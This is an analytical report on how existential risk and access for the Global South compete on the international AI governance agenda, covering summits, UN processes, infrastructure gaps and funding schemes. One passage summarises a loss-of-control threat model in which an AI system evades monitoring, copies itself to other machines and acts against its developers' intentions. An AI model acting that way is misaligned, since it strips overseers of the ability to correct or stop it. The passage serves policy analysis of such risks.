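# Access, Inclusion and Existential Risk on the International AI Governance Agenda, and the Influence of the Global South

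## Existential risk, access and the Global South: the terms and the forums

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of international diplomacy in 2023. Since then governments have brought two large worries to the same meetings. One is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The other is that a few countries and companies will own the technology and write its rules, while most of the world's people get little use of it and no say in how it develops.

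The main subject of international AI meetings seems to have shifted from human extinction towards inclusion, but less completely than is commonly said. In the common account, the series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023 with talk of extinction and had moved on to development by the time it reached New Delhi in 2026. The titles fit this account, changing from "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. But the governments at the first summit already mentioned the digital divide in their declaration, and catastrophic risk returned strongly to debate at the United Nations in September 2026. Separating some terms that speakers at these meetings often treat as the same helps to show what changed.

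### Existential, catastrophic and frontier risk

An existential risk threatens either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition is quoted in a technical report by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), then a research centre at Oxford. The institute's researchers thought "extinction risk" was sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it, but the term is narrower. It leaves out catastrophes in which people survive indefinitely under conditions they can never repair.

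Catastrophic risk is the wider term and covers very large-scale harm, including harm short of extinction. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, marks the boundary by distinguishing "endurable" from "terminal" risks. People recover from or cope with an endurable disaster, while a terminal one destroys or permanently cripples them. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but very probably endurable. Most official texts on AI use "catastrophic", so a government that signs one has not endorsed any claim about extinction.

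"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risks are the dangers that come with those models' most advanced capabilities. "AI safety" in the narrow sense means preventing severe harm from misuse or loss of control of AI, while in the broad sense it means preventing any serious harm from AI, including discrimination or lost livelihoods. Much of the disagreement between governments is about which sense they have in mind.

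Misuse is the more familiar of the two narrow concerns. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit, describes criminals and state-linked attackers already using general-purpose AI in cyber operations, and an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is uncertain how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold novices back. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and change, make misuse harder to stop because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Bengio and colleagues also note that these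 models are especially valuable to people and institutions with few resources, so publishing them affects access as well as misuse.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This could happen without a malicious user, but three conditions would have to hold together. A system would need abilities that let it undermine human control, such as carrying out long plans unaided, evading monitoring and copying itself to other machines. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions, either because somebody instructed it to or because training gave it goals its developers did not want. And people would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for instance with access to cloud computing or an energy grid. Some experts think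 loss of control could end in human extinction. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet bring about such a scenario but were improving in the relevant skills. That judgement quickly became dated. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that by mid-2026 alarm about cybersecurity, after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview, was beginning to change the calculation about setting red lines for uncontrollable AI.

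Researchers had discussed these dangers for decades, and Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines escaping human control. The subject entered politics on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatures. The statement calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

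The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) carried the preamble, in which they wrote that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In their online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of opinions that people can hold in public without looking eccentric. The statement commits its signers to very little, as it contains no probability, date or policy, but it gave politicians a comparison to use. In early June the press reported that Britain would host a summit on AI, and in October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, likened the danger to nuclear war a week before his guests arrived. It is hard to show whether the statement caused any of this, since interest in AI was already high after the release of ChatGPT.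 The Center for AI Safety also acknowledged harms that people around the world were already feeling, but its press release contains nothing about who can use AI.

### Access, inclusion and the AI divide

Access is the practical ability of people and countries to use, adapt and build AI. It depends on internet connections, computing power, data, skills and models at an affordable price. Inclusion is more demanding because it means sharing in the benefits of AI and in decisions about it. A health ministry that rents a foreign company's model has some access, but it is not included if nobody asked it which diseases, languages or failures the developers should test for. The "AI divide" is the gap between countries, and between groups within them, in access to AI and in the ability to shape it. "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and infrastructure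 to use and govern AI.

"Global South" is a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. These countries do not form a bloc, and they differ in wealth, political system and what they want from AI. China is hard to place because it is a leading AI power that also presents itself as a developing country. Some writers prefer the term "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses it for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation and whose people outsiders have treated as racial minorities.

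The concern about access predates the current generation of AI. At the UN it grew out of arguments about development and the "digital divide", the gap in access to computers and the internet, which was a main subject of the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Okolo and Raji argue that AI has turned this gap into a new one. Poor schooling and scarce university places leave a country with few specialists, and those it trains often leave for better salaries and equipment abroad. Weak connections and a lack of data centres make it harder to collect and process local data, so the models people use reflect other societies. The countries with the AI industry also write the rules. Okolo and Raji cite the principles of the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy economies, and the EU's AI Act. Both gained influence without the involvement of most Global Majority countries.

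A separate line of thought, from research on AI ethics, is concerned less with the lack of AI than with what the industry does to people. Marie-Therese Png, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave an early statement of it in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), which drew together work by scholars and activists on the South's place in the AI economy. Workers there label data for low pay. Companies collect data and minerals and keep most of the revenue, while foreign firms own much of the infrastructure. Some firms also test products where legal protection is weak. Her example is Cambridge Analytica, which used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before Western democracies.

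Png doubted that inviting more people to meetings would fix any of this. She borrowed the phrase "paradox of participation" from development studies to describe cases where more people take part but the harms continue, because control over money, agendas and decisions doesn't change. She proposed three roles for Southern governments, researchers and civil society: challenging governance bodies that exclude them, providing expertise on the harms and how they appear locally, and offering other ways of governing, including coalitions among developing countries.

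Png's paper treats this agenda as compatible with concern about catastrophe. She lists "runaway AI" among the dangers that Northern debate had already identified, next to autonomous weapons and bias, and writes that Southern discussion expands the list. The paper is a limited guide to what states want, because its sources are mostly critical scholars and campaigners. A campaigner worried about data extraction may want fewer foreign AI products in the country, while a minister may want many more. Png describes such a split in Kenya, where the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission went to court against the national digital identity system that the government built.

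### Who invites and who votes

The AI summits have no charter and no fixed membership. The host government chooses the title, the themes and the guests, and its officials draft the closing declaration and negotiate it with the delegations. There is no vote on the text, and each government decides whether to endorse it. The host therefore has a great deal of control over the subject, which can change whenever the host does. Britain invited a fairly small group in 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. India received delegations from over 100 countries in 2026.

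Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, regardless of its wealth or computing power. Any member can propose a draft resolution and seek co-sponsors. Most questions need a simple majority, although diplomats usually negotiate until they can adopt a text without a vote. These resolutions do not bind states, but they can set up new bodies and assign work to the UN secretariat. Png notes that coalitions of developing countries such as the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement represent about two-thirds of the UN's members, so a proposal on capacity-building starts with a likely majority there, whereas at a summit its initial prospects depend on the host's view of it.

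Several smaller clubs also issue texts on AI, but their reach is narrow. They include the G7 (seven wealthy democracies), the OECD, the G20 (the largest economies) and BRICS (emerging powers including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, cites its 2024 finding that only the G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important international initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none.

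Equal votes do not give countries chips or engineers, and small diplomatic missions struggle to follow every negotiation. Chesterman recalls that when states discussed AI institutions at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was little appetite for an ambitious new structure and even less money for one. UN seats also belong to governments. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions* (2026) describes an African digital-rights organisation using the UN's own process that March to ask for meaningful participation. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC, makes a harsher complaint about the summits. Drawing on meetings with more than 500 participants, it concludes that Northern governments and companies had captured the summits from Bletchley to Paris and that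 civil society's part in them was largely symbolic. Civil society groups have an interest in saying so, but the host's control over invitations makes the complaint credible.

The summits and the UN now have separate sources of scientific advice. The summits produced the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN has a Scientific Panel of 40 experts, who report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting open to all member states. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of the summit report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping topics such as bias and environmental damage, partly to complement the UN panel. This division of work is sensible, but it may make it easier for governments to leave catastrophic risks to the summits and everything else to the UN, even though more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria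 and Rwanda, nominated advisers to the summit report.

### What it means to be "on the agenda"

Claims that existential risk has pushed access off the agenda, or the reverse, are hard to check unless "agenda" is defined. The easiest evidence to check is whether a declaration or resolution names the subject. Anyone can compare these public texts line by line, but a clause is easy to add, and drafters may include one only to win a signature.

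Staff and money are a stronger sign of priority. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute during the 2023 summit and the United States announced its own, so both governments quickly had officials assigned to frontier risk. For access, the equivalent would be funded training, shared computing power or a UN office with a budget. A comparison has to allow for the fact that a UN programme needs contributions from many governments, while a national institute needs only one treasury's approval.

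Speaking time is harder to measure and includes who gets the main stage, which subjects have their own sessions, and whether ministers or only junior officials attend. Png's paradox applies especially here, since a conference can give half its panels to speakers from the South while the negotiators finish the text in another room.

| Date | Event | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk | Private initiative |
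| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Summit |
| March 2024 | General Assembly adopts its first resolution devoted to AI | UN |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Summit |
| July 2024 | General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI capacity-building | UN |
| July 2024 | African Union releases its continental AI strategy | Regional body |
| September 2024 | Summit of the Future adopts the Global Digital Compact | UN |
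| January 2025 | First *International AI Safety Report* | Summit series |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Summit |
| August 2025 | General Assembly sets up the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue | UN |
| February 2026 | Second *International AI Safety Report*; AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, the first in the Global South | Summit |
| July 2026 | First meeting of the UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | UN |
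| September 2026 | Catastrophic risk returns strongly to UN debate | UN |

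## The gap in access to AI and the programmes meant to close it

A farmer who wants to ask a phone about a sick crop needs electricity to charge it, a mobile signal and a data plan. The question is processed in a data centre, often in another country, by a model that must work in the farmer's language and give relevant information about local crops. The farmer also has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. If one of these things is missing, the others are of little use, so a single figure for "the AI divide" doesn't show what people lack.

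World Bank staff (2025) sort the requirements for access to AI into "Four Cs": connectivity, compute (computing power), context (local languages and data) and competency (skills). All four depend on electricity, and each costs money. The gaps differ in size and in how fast they are closing.

### Electricity and internet connections

Electricity powers phones, mobile masts and the computers in clinics and schools. WHO's *655 million people still living without electricity* (2026) gives the world total for 2024. allAfrica's *Sub-Saharan Africa Accounts for 86% of Global Electricity Access Gap* (2026) reports that 563 million of those people live in the region, whose share of the gap was 49% in 2010. Between 2022 and 2024 the region gained about 42 million connections a year, but its population grew by about 38 million a year, so the number of people without power fell by only about 4 million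 a year. At that pace, closing the region's gap would take some 140 years. An International Energy Agency commentary, Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues' *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025* (2026), suggests that the pace may have picked up since.

Speakers discussing the digital divide most often say that 2.2 billion people are offline. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, first published that figure as its estimate for 2025. ITU (2026) has since revised the 2025 estimate to 2.1 billion and estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, are offline in 2026. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

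ITU estimates that mobile networks of 3G or better cover 97% of the world's population, while 76% use the internet. At least seven in eight people who are offline therefore already have coverage, and building more masts would help only a small minority of them. Many have no phone. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own one, against more than 95% in high-income countries. Others cannot afford data, cannot read well enough to use the internet, or see little reason to go online.

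People in poor countries who do get online often have slower connections and use less data. Fast 5G networks cover 86% of the population in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 20 GB a month in high-income countries and 3.4 GB in low-income ones. A typed question to an AI model uses very little data, but speech, photographs and video, which would most help people who cannot read, use much more.

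The Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which the UN agencies ITU and UNESCO created, set a target for broadband in developing countries to cost no more than 2% of monthly gross national income (GNI) per head by 2025. ITU (2025) found that 130 of the 205 economies with data met the target for mobile broadband that year. In the least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest and most vulnerable states, the median price was still 6.1% of monthly GNI per head in 2026, about three times the target.

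Averages also understate how expensive mobile data is for the poor. ITU (2025) calculated that in nine out of ten low-income economies, a mobile plan with 5 GB of data costs more than 10% of average monthly income. For the poorest 40% of earners in those countries, it costs closer to 20% of their income. These households would probably ration data before they tried an AI model.

### Computing power

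Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and answering each user's question takes a little more. A country without the computing power for either can still use AI through data centres abroad, but its researchers cannot train or adapt a model unless they can pay a foreign supplier. Its users may also get slower answers because their requests have to travel further.

Speeches on the gap in access to AI often cite two statistics from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. The first is that high-income countries host 86% of top high-performance computing. This was their share of the machines on the TOP500 list, a ranking of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, in June 2025. Their share of the list's computing capacity was 97%. The second is that low-income countries have under 0.1% of data-centre capacity, compared with 77% for high-income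 countries and 18% for upper-middle-income countries. These figures measure the electrical power of "co-location" centres, where many customers rent space for their own servers.

Neither number measures AI capacity directly. The TOP500 depends on owners submitting their machines, and Chinese operators have largely stopped doing so, which probably makes China look weaker than it is. Co-location figures leave out the giant sites that companies such as Google and Microsoft build for themselves, where a large part of AI computing takes place. The World Bank's researchers call their findings "just indicative" because companies and governments guard the details. The data are also more than a year old, and the industry has grown very quickly. Still, only extraordinary errors would change the picture for low-income countries, and including the missing private sites would most likely widen the measured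 gap.

An NZ Herald report illustrates the gap in access to AI computing. In Argentina, which is not a poor country by world standards, Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba, was running one of the country's most advanced AI computing hubs in a converted room. At around the same time, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was visiting the site of his company's data centre in Texas, which has an estimated cost of $60 billion and its own natural gas plant.

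Countries can get computing power without building their own data centres. World Bank researchers stress that it trades easily across borders, and renting it from a cloud provider avoids the upfront cost. Local data centres need cheap, reliable electricity and enough customers to keep them busy. IFC, the World Bank Group's private investment arm, adds that larger data centres spread the cost of land, grid connection and cooling better, which puts small national projects at a disadvantage. On this view, a government with little money should spend it on connectivity and skills, and rent computing power.

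Poor countries hardly rent computing power either. In 2023 low-income countries bought roughly 0% of US cloud service exports, lower-middle-income countries 2% and high-income countries 84%. The United States accounts for an estimated 87% of global cloud exports, so most countries that do rent depend on a few American companies, although Chinese providers have gained ground in East Asia. According to the World Bank's researchers, the drawbacks of renting include limited control and dependence on one supplier's proprietary services. I think ownership matters less for the poorest countries, because neither owning nor renting helps them without customers who are online and able to pay. It matters more for larger countries such as India or Brazil, which have enough demand to fill a data centre and more to lose if a supplier withdraws.

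### Languages and local data

A language model learns from text, and a speech system learns from transcribed recordings. In languages with little of either, these systems make more mistakes, and a patient or farmer may receive advice on a question they didn't ask. Safeguards against misuse can also be weaker in these languages.

The figure campaigners cite most comes from the Gates Foundation's annual Goalkeepers report, which allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) quotes at length. The best speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, which makes a Yoruba transcript close to useless. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and its neighbours. The foundation blames the training data, because English sources supplied more than nine-tenths of what developers fed into the early large language models.

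The Yoruba figure needs careful interpretation. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The result depends on the recordings as well as the model, because clean read-aloud speech is much easier to recognise than conversation. Written Yoruba marks tone with accents, so some scoring methods may count a word as wrong when only an accent is missing. Microsoft's *Paza* project offers a better basis for comparison, a public ranking of 52 speech and language models on 39 African languages, with several kinds of speech for each.

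Gaps in speech recognition can shrink fairly fast when someone funds local recordings. UNICEF's *AI in Play* describes work with three West African organisations that collected data, adapted existing models and tested them in schools and clinics. By April 2026 the word error rate for Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali, had fallen from 42% to 22%. That is still high for a clinic, and the figures don't show whether children learned more or patients recovered sooner.

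Repeating this for every language is harder. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language barriers, ran a project on African language AI from September 2024 to March 2026 and concluded that present data and investment are unlikely to be enough for most of the continent's more than 2,300 languages. Its researchers also note that African languages lag behind those of other parts of the Global South, including India. This is hard to reconcile with the Goalkeepers claim that AI improves every month for a billion mainly English-speaking people and stays the same for the other seven billion. AI serves speakers of Mandarin, French and, increasingly, Hindi much better than speakers of Yoruba.

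More data may not solve the problem, even where there is money. One essay in Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues' *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection on the New Delhi summit, argues that inclusion has to begin earlier, with the people who write, digitise and record a language. A company can buy a thousand hours of speech without giving the speakers any say in its use. Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* describes one alternative, the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities upload material on their own terms.

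The same report gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her waters have broken, which may be translated into English as "thrown away water". A nurse who read only the translation could miss that she was in labour.

### Skills, and the evidence from clinics

Skills are the hardest part of access to measure. Usage is an indirect measure. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page cites Anthropic data on the use of Claude, in which poorer countries' usage scores are about a tenth of those in high-income countries. The scores cover only one company's product and also reflect price, language and connectivity, so they cannot show how much of the gap training would close.

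Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's electronic notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some with clinicians who had the tool and some with clinicians who did not. In a sample of records that independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

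However, patients did not report feeling better to a statistically significant degree. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so the study may have been too small to detect a benefit, or the errors the tool prevented may have mattered less than they seemed to. The researchers also found that clinicians often left the tool's warnings unresolved until managers coached them and tracked how they responded.

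OpenAI had an interest in the result, and its staff took part in the research. The setting was also favourable, because Penda's clinics already had electricity, an internet connection, electronic records and staff who write their notes in English. A rural health post with none of these could not have run the trial. The study is good evidence that AI can improve care where the other layers of access are in place, but it gives little indication of what would happen elsewhere.

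### What a paid assistant costs

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at $20 a month, and several competitors chose the same price for their standard paid plans. The World Bank classed a country as low-income if its GNI per head was $1,135 or less in 2024, and as high-income if it was above $13,935. A $20 subscription is about 21% of monthly GNI per head at the low-income threshold and 1.7% at the high-income threshold. The Broadband Commission's target is for entry-level broadband to cost less than 2% of monthly GNI per head.

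| Average income per head | Per year | Per month | $20 plan as a share of monthly income | Price that would equal 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest possible low-income country | $1,135 | $95 | 21% | $1.89 |
| Poorest possible high-income country | $13,935 | $1,161 | 1.7% | $23 |
| United States | about $83,700 | about $6,975 | 0.3% | about $140 |

The assistant costs at least 21% of average income in every low-income country, because the country in the first row is the richest of them. In most low-income countries, a 5 GB broadband plan costs more than another 10%, bringing the total to over 30%. An average American pays about 0.3% of their income for the assistant.

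The 2% target is a harsh standard for premium chatbots because they are optional, while people need broadband, which the target was set for, to do anything else online. Free versions exist, with usage limits and often weaker models. In 2025 OpenAI also introduced a cheaper plan in India at 399 rupees a month, a little under $5. At $5, the share in the first row would fall to about 5%, still more than twice the target. A clinic or ministry can also buy access in bulk and spread the cost over many users. But the table probably understates the burden on an ordinary user, because GNI per head includes company profits and government revenue, and most people earn less than the average.

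### How large the gains might be

In its January 2026 update to the *World Economic Outlook*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to global growth that year, and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term. Over ten years, the medium-term gains would make the world economy about 1% to 8% larger than it would otherwise be. The range is wide because the gains depend on how quickly firms adopt AI and how well countries prepare for it. The IMF also warned that a fall in technology companies' share prices could reduce growth.

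These estimates are for the whole world, and poor countries may get a small part of the gain. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier IMF study, found that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Rich countries have more office work that AI can speed up, and they are better prepared to use AI and have better access to it. Improving preparation and access in poor countries would narrow the difference but not remove it, because an economy of small farms has fewer tasks that today's AI can do.

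World Bank staff attach similar conditions, writing that without the Four Cs the promise of AI could remain out of reach for much of the world. They are more hopeful about "small AI", tools that run on ordinary devices and need little infrastructure, such as an application that helps doctors read health data. If they are right, some of the benefits could arrive before data centres are built. The case for access does not depend on the highest forecasts, but the low end of the IMF range is close to zero, which would matter to a finance minister choosing between AI and rural electricity.

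### Who pays for the remedies

India wrote the **Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI** for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "Diffusion" is the spread of a technology through an economy. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* summarises the charter as a framework for wider access to foundational AI tools and support for local innovation. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* reports that Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, co-wrote an article presenting the approach as a move away from the concentration of resources.

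The Charter commits nobody to pay for anything, and gives developing countries only a phrase to quote in later negotiations. In the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs published, governments describe it as voluntary and non-binding and only "take note of" it, which in diplomatic language is weaker than endorsing it. A commentary from Harvard's Ash Center calls it "endorsed", which goes further than the text. The commentary also notes that governments struggle to define diffusion, which could mean the number of people using AI tools, the number of local businesses building on them, or the share of the economy that relies on them. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether the Charter has worked.

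France launched the Public Interest AI platform, which operates as Current AI, at the Paris summit in February 2025. At launch, the French government, several philanthropic foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce pledged $400 million towards a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The pledges were not yet spending, and the remaining $2.1 billion was only an ambition. The organisation funds open datasets, open-source tools and ways to hold AI developers to account, so its grants and shared tools are more likely to go to research groups or non-profits than to governments.

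António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed a larger public scheme, which his advisory body on AI recommended in 2024. The global fund would give researchers and developers in poorer countries shared computing power, datasets, testing tools and help with governance. At the New Delhi summit Guterres set a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions, which he said was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. The World Bank's researchers cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested $104 billion in AI data centres in 2024 alone, and their spending has risen steeply since. If donors provide the $3 billion, it would be too little for even one country to compete at the frontier of AI, but it could pay for a good deal of training, data collection and rented computing time.

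Philanthropy has moved faster. The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, according to *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* (Hindustan Times, September 2026). Education and health care will each receive 40%, and agriculture 10%. Only the remaining 10%, about $100 million, will go to the underlying digital foundations, including datasets in languages that AI tools do not yet support. Some of the education money is for classrooms in the United States.

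A week later the foundation brought together 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in neglected languages. They aim for more than 3 billion people to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the partners were still working out how to govern the coalition, and that a secretariat would track what each had promised. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged that the company's products lag in many African languages. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said he would want to build the datasets "even if AI was frozen right now", which implies that much of the work on access needs no further advance in frontier AI.

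India's subsidised computing is the most concrete of these programmes, and it serves people in India. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years, and set aside the largest part for computing. Private data-centre companies own most of the machines. The government negotiates prices with them and pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. By early 2026 the scheme offered more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, at about 65 rupees, or less than a dollar, per chip per hour. Running 64 of them continuously for 30 days would cost a team about 3 million rupees, around $33,000.

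The largest early beneficiary was Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that received access to 4,096 chips to build language models for India. It presented its own models at the New Delhi summit. That is a real result, but 38,000 chips for a country of 1.4 billion people is modest next to the millions that World Bank researchers attribute to the largest American companies.

Spending has been slower than planned. The government first budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the financial year to March 2025 and 20 billion for the year to March 2026, then revised its estimates to about 1.7 billion and 8 billion. The revised figures for the two years add up to about 9% of the five-year total. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, since the state pays only when somebody uses the chips. It could also mean that few Indian organisations have the staff and data to use them, in which case cheaper chips would not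 be the first priority. The Carnegie collection by Singh and colleagues also treats the direction of the policy as an open question, and includes an essay that weighs "strategic leverage" against "sovereignty moonshots".

Few poorer countries could copy the scheme, which relies on a domestic data-centre industry to supply the chips, thousands of engineers to use them and a government that can afford the subsidy. A low-income country would have to rent chips from abroad or accept technology that the United States or China offers for its own reasons.

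## What the AI summits declared, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

India's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and France's Current AI both began at AI summits, a series Britain started in 2023 to discuss the safety of the most advanced models. The four closing declarations are the best public record of how the summits' agenda widened. They are short and have no legal force, and officials had settled almost all the wording of at least the last two before those summits opened.

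### How a host shapes a summit

Britain set the subject of the first summit two months in advance, when on 4 September 2023 it published five objectives, three of which named frontier AI. In late October it added a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150. Many participants raised bias, elections or inequality, but the programme centred on frontier AI.

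Later hosts involved more participants in the preparation. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, a working group on governance met for seven months with one Indian and one French co-chair. According to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's members came from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

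India set up seven working groups for the New Delhi summit, which met between October 2025 and January 2026. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page by an Indian technology-policy specialist, lists their chairs. An Indian official led each group, and six groups also had foreign co-chairs. Seven of the eleven foreign co-chairs were from the Global South: Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Britain had been the only chair at Bletchley. It is hard to judge how much the co-chairs changed, because India still drafted the final declaration.

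Documents from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, show how early the drafting ended. The Council sent its members the Paris text on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, in a note titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025). It circulated the New Delhi text nine days before the leaders met, under the title *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026). Apart from a blank for the number of countries, that draft differs from the final version only in a few grammatical corrections. A government arriving in New Delhi could choose whether to sign but could no longer expect to change the content.

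*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, calls the series an "improvised sequence" and recommends a more formal structure. It covers how hosts and participants are chosen, who sets the agenda and whether there should be a secretariat. The report credits the loose format with some early successes, such as concrete commitments from governments and companies. A permanent secretariat would keep the summits' subject more stable from year to year, but a country would have less reason to volunteer as host if it couldn't bring its own priorities.

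### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined them a year later. The original 28 included the United States and China, as well as Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration uses "catastrophic" only once and never uses "existential" or "extinction", although Rishi Sunak had compared the danger to nuclear war a week earlier. States as different as Kenya, China and the United States could agree that AI might cause catastrophic harm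 without taking a position on whether it could end humanity.

Access was on the summits' agenda from the beginning. In a passage on the digital divide, the signatories of the same declaration welcomed "development-orientated approaches and policies that could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". They also linked AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the 2030 targets on poverty, health and education.

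The Bletchley Declaration gave much less weight to helping developing countries than to frontier risk. On frontier AI, the governments agreed on two tasks: building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and making national policies to deal with them. They backed the first with the expert review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. For developing countries, they only "welcomed" policies that "could help", without naming anyone to carry them out.

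The Chair's Summary records a wider conversation, in which participants noted that developing countries may lack the technology needed to build AI but will still feel its effects. Some ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical needs. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The summary also lists eight more ambitious ideas for future meetings. Most concern testing and controlling models, and the last concerns equity. Britain wrote the summary, so it is weak evidence of how sharply participants disagreed, but it does report "a range of views" on which risks should come first.

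### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next meeting, which was smaller and produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. The leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), was the first summit declaration to include inclusion in its title. It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and calls for bridging "AI and digital divides between and within countries".

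Only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, all of them high-income economies. None was African or Latin American, and neither India nor China signed. The leaders promised to include a wide range of people in later discussions of AI governance. In an annex, they agreed to work towards a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

The ministers met a day later. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed their statement, including Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, but not China. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the statement along with the other two Seoul texts.

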